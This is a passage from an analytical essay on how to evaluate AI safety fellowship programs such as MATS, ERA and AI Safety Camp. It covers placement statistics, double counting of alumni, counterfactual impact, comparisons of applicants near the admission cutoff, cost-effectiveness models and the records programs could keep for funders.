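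| Pivotal | – | – | Names employers and organizations that alumni founded |
| ERA | – | – | Names 27 alumni and their employers |

These numbers don't give a fair ranking of the programs because each measures something different. Anthropic counts only the fellows it hired itself, so its figure excludes a fellow who joins Redwood Research. The LASR figure could include someone who took a safety job and has since left it. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said they were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% in independent research. Astra's definition would probably exclude many of the independent researchers.

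MATS also measured its employment figures at different times after the program. About five months after its spring 2024 extension, it found that 61% of the fellows were working full-time on AI safety. The alumni counted in its 80% figure had at least nine months to find work, and some had more than three years. In its call for summer 2026, MATS gave the same 80% for all its alumni, which would include the 175 fellows from the two cohorts that finished in 2025. Its call for autumn 2026 again limited the figure to alumni who graduated before 2025.

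The share of fellows Anthropic hires has fallen from the more than 40% it reported for its first cohort. That may only mean that recent fellows have had less time to join the company, or that the program, now past 200 fellows, has grown faster than the company's safety teams.

Missing answers can matter more than any of this. Only 46% of alumni answered the 2024 MATS survey, so the true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. In the 2025 survey, between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort said they worked at an AI safety organization. MATS treats those results as an upper bound because the survey was voluntary. Lists of names have a similar problem and also go out of date. ERA's list places one former fellow at GovAI, but her profile on the same page places her at Microsoft.

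Programs also admit different people, and one that picks experienced researchers should place more of them than one that picks students, even if it teaches them nothing. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay estimates that about 80% of alumni across nine fellowships still work in AI safety. He made the estimate quickly, with AI tools and no formal definition, but if it is roughly right, 80% is ordinary for a selective program.

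In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited what 17 programs publish about their results.

| What the program publishes | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with people who did not take part | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before the cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of its survey | 2 |
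| The limits of its method, next to the main figure | 2 |

### When two programs count the same person

Suppose two programs have 100 alumni each, and 80 from each have AI safety jobs. Twenty people did both programs and all found jobs, so each program counts them. Adding the totals gives 160 people placed, but only 140 people have jobs. Counting each person once lowers the placement rate only from 80% to 78%, because the 20 also appear twice among the alumni. Double counting therefore matters most when a funder adds up placements or calculates the cost per placement.

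More than a fifth of the fellows in Clay's data had done at least one other fellowship, which is enough overlap to matter. One grantmaker at Coefficient Giving did ERA, then GovAI's fellowship, and found the second more helpful, but both programs can truthfully claim to have helped that person.

Removing duplicates corrects the total but doesn't show which program deserves the credit. The 20 people might have been ready for work after the first program, or they might have needed both. Each program could at least report that 60 of its 80 people did only that program and 20 also did another.

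A funder can also ask people who already work in the field what led them to it. In 2023, Coefficient surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or likely to, about the main influences on their careers. A university group was among the top four influences for 82 of them, and MATS was for six. MATS was still small then, so the results are weak evidence of its value today, but the method counts each person once and lets them credit several programs.

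### What fellows would have done otherwise

Even an accurate placement rate doesn't show what a program changed. As Thomas-Walters explains, a placement adds to the field only if the fellow would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone just as good.

Suppose a program spends $4.08 million on 100 fellows, at the $40,800 that MATS asks for each extra fellow, and 80 of them get AI safety jobs. Without the program, 60 of those 80 would have got such jobs. For half of the remaining 20, the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good.

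| What the funder counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows with AI safety jobs | 80 | $51,000 |
| Fellows who would not have had such a job | 20 | $204,000 |
| Fellows whose employer had no equally good alternative | 10 | $408,000 |

The last row may matter more as the number of newcomers grows. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026. Nobody has publicly tested how often employers have an equally good second choice, though someone could ask employers when they make an offer.

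The table leaves out speed, which Kidd considers the main purpose of MATS. If the 60 fellows who would have found jobs anyway started six months earlier, they did up to 30 extra years of work between them. Programs also save employers time by screening candidates, even when the same number of people end up with jobs.

Programs have mostly measured these effects by asking their own alumni. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS added these two answers together, although they mean very different things. 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

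In the same survey, 30% said they would have done MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that such motivated people would have entered the field anyway. But they may also have been willing to work unpaid because they saw no other way to get a mentor, so their answer is consistent with MATS having had either a large or a small effect.

### Comparing applicants near the cutoff

A better way to estimate the effect is to compare applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed. If the two groups were about equally promising when they applied, a later difference between them is probably due to the program. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design* when selection uses a score with a fixed cutoff.

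Thomas-Walters proposes checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are often visible on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study wouldn't depend on a survey. Programs already have the application scores, but they collected them to choose fellows, so using the scores for research would require applicants' consent or another legal basis.

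To estimate the effect of MATS in summer 2026, researchers should compare the lowest-ranked applicants who got offers with the 63 people on the waiting list. The analysis has to account for people on the list who will have got in later. Comparing applicants just above and just below the score cutoff for the last stage wouldn't show the program's effect, because hardly anyone in either group became a fellow.

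One cohort is too small for a precise answer. Suppose 80% of the last 63 people with offers have AI safety jobs, compared with 60% of the 63 on the waiting list. The difference is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. With 300 people in each group, the margin would be about 7 points. A program the size of ERA would have to pool its data with other programs, and the result would describe the whole group.

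Pooling works only if the programs agree on the outcomes and the analysis before they see any data. Otherwise a program could analyze its data privately and publish the results only if they looked good. The people who classify the jobs should also not know which applicants got in.

The comparison covers only applicants near the cutoff. Someone who works with ML4Good objected that its short courses exist mainly for the best three people out of 15, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither side offered data. Applicants near the cutoff are the right people to study when a funder is deciding whether to pay for ten more places, but their results are a poor guide to whether the whole program should exist.

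A lottery among applicants of similar promise would provide stronger evidence, and one commenter suggested giving the losers a certificate to show that they had qualified. Kidd opposes randomizing admission to MATS because mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and weaker fellows would waste their time. He also thinks the results would take 6 to 18 months and arrive too late to be much use. These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to studying admissions decisions that MATS has already made.

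### When rejected applicants join another program

Applicants MATS turns down may do Astra or LASR Labs instead. Comparing them with accepted applicants then measures MATS against the other options rather than against no training.

Suppose 80% of people who do any fellowship have an AI safety job 18 months later, compared with 60% of similar people who do none. Suppose also that half of the applicants who just missed getting into MATS join another program. Then 70% of all the near misses will have AI safety jobs. Comparing MATS fellows with the near misses would show a gain of 10 percentage points, although doing a fellowship raises a person's chances by 20.

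The field may still gain the full 20 points from an extra place at MATS even if the person who takes it would otherwise have gone to ERA, because ERA can give its place to someone who had none. If ERA leaves the place empty, the average gain is only 10 points. So the same result at MATS can mean a different gain for the field, depending on whether other programs fill their vacancies.

The measured gain also shrinks as more programs open, even if MATS stays just as good, so a smaller gain in 2026 than in 2022 doesn't by itself show that MATS has declined. Excluding near misses who joined another program doesn't solve the problem, because those who remain are mostly people whom several programs rejected or who stopped applying, and they are no longer similar to the fellows.

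### Earlier evaluations

According to Thomas-Walters, AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programs to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The 2024 assessment covered 101 people from three online editions. Twenty-one of them published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, and eight of those had no earlier experience in related research.

The evaluators estimated from this that 5% to 10% of participants became safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. With a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 for 100 people, the cost per new researcher was between $6,000 and $60,000, most likely $12,000 to $30,000. They had no comparison group, so they had to assume that people like the eight would not have entered the field anyway. They disclosed that their firm's directors had attended the camp, and they used one of those directors as their example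 of a typical researcher it had produced.

The evaluators compared this cost with the roughly $80,000 a year it takes to fund an independent researcher. Kidd objected that training, which requires mentors, usually limits the number of new researchers more than money does. A cost in dollars leaves out mentors' time, the scarcest input. In the example of 100 fellows, an hour a week with each fellow for twelve weeks comes to 1,200 mentor hours, or 120 for each of the ten people in the last row. A program with a low dollar cost could still use many mentor hours for each such person. Kidd also thought the assessment should have given the camp credit for people who learned to lead research there.

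The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had already tried to put different programs on a single scale. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures them in *quality-adjusted research years*, where one unit is a year of full-time work by an average machine-learning scientist at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant as making models robust to attack. For each participant, the formula is:

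research years = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt

The integral runs over 60 years. The weight s depends on the person's role and is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student. The other variables are ability (a), time spent on research (h), relevance of the topic (r), productivity (p), the discount for later work (d) and the chance that the person still works in AI (q). The benefit of a program is the total with it minus the total without it.

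In the Center's simplest example, a $200,000 program supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, works for 58 years, and would have chosen an irrelevant topic without the program. That gives 0.02 × 58, or 1.16, research years per student and 11.6 in total. This is equivalent to 58 research years per $1 million.

The full model's estimates depend heavily on its assumptions. The estimate for an undergraduate research stipend program started at 560 research years per $1 million, rose to 18,000 once the model included ability and the relevance of research topics, and fell to 340 after discounting and two other adjustments. The Center values research 20% less for each year of delay, so ten years of work starting now count as about 4.5. When one of the AI Safety Camp evaluators estimated the camp's value in the same units, the first result was 333 per $1 million,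 and corrections for the discount and people's roles cut it to about 75.

The order of the programs was more stable than the totals. Stipends ranked above a university student group (140), a summer course (19) and a ten-day program for high-school students (4.7). The Center called its inputs first guesses and did not want the model to settle funding decisions. The model is useful for finding out which assumption a decision depends on, but it can't replace measuring what people do with and without a program, because that difference is one of its inputs.

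### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

More evaluation may exist than programs have published. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal investigations of MATS, but other donors can't check them and small programs can't learn from them. MATS is also preparing a new analysis of its impact. ERA said in 2023 that it was doing its own evaluation and might publish it, but its outcomes page still relies on names and testimonials.

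ML4Good was not among the 17 programs, but it responded to the audit by publishing its impact assessment, including its response rate and full cost per outcome. It aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

Nobody seems to have done the study across programs that Kidd suggested. In his reply to the AI Safety Camp assessment, he wanted funders to judge each program by how well it does its own part of the training, counting both money and mentors' time. In the discussion of the audit, he suggested a database that would trace the careers of everyone in AI safety. Clay's data comes closest, but it covers at most half of the alumni and none of the rejected applicants. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database of participants and applicants who agree to share their information, which could make such a study much easier.

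### Records every program could keep

Four records would answer most of a funder's questions, provided that every program kept them in the same form.

| Record | When to collect it | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Other offers | When the applicant replies to the offer | Programs and jobs offered, and what the person would do without this place |
| Mentor's alternative | When the mentor signs up | Hours promised, and whether they would otherwise go to another program, the mentor's own research or junior colleagues |
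| Cost | After the cohort and its extensions | All spending, including staff and office, with the number of fellow-weeks and mentor hours |
| Later work | One and two years after the admission decision | Employer, role, hours and source of pay, plus any other fellowships |

Programs should record the later work of both fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place, counting from the same date for both groups. They should list jobs, independent research, PhDs and further fellowships separately, so that a funder can choose which to count. They should keep people they can't find in the table and mark them as missing.

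The work is manageable. MATS would have had fewer than 200 people to follow from summer 2026, counting everyone who received an offer or a place on the waiting list. Looking each person up once would take a little over 30 hours, at ten minutes per person.

### When to expand, merge or close a program

A funder can use the mentor and cost records first, because they are ready long before anyone knows where the fellows will work. If most of a new program's mentors would otherwise have supervised at MATS, and MATS can't replace them, the places they supervise aren't additional, even if placement figures are good two years later.

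A program deserves to grow if most of its mentors would not have supervised elsewhere, it is turning away people its mentors wanted, and its fellows do clearly better than the applicants it narrowly rejected. The funder should also check that the extra places would have the same kind of mentors, because a program that does well with eight mentors who are new to supervising may have to recruit the next eight from MATS.

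Merging makes sense when the mentors are new but the fixed cost per fellow is high. The programs can share a parent organization and still make their own admissions decisions. The case for merging is stronger if many fellows held offers from both programs, since the two are probably recruiting the same people. A full merger is riskier if some mentors joined only because the program was separate, and the mentor records should show how many did.

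A funder should consider closing a program if most of its mentors would move to another program with room for them, and the applicants it narrowly rejected do as well as its fellows. Those applicants may have done well because other programs took them. In that case, closing the program does little harm only if those programs could also take its fellows without turning other people away.

Funders shouldn't judge an added program by job results from one small cohort. If 20 of 25 fellows find AI safety jobs, the placement rate is 80%, plus or minus about 16 points. Two or three cohorts give a better estimate. Meanwhile, a funder can ask outside experts to judge the best few projects without knowing which program they came from. This would help identify a program whose value comes from one or two exceptional people, which the placement rate would miss.
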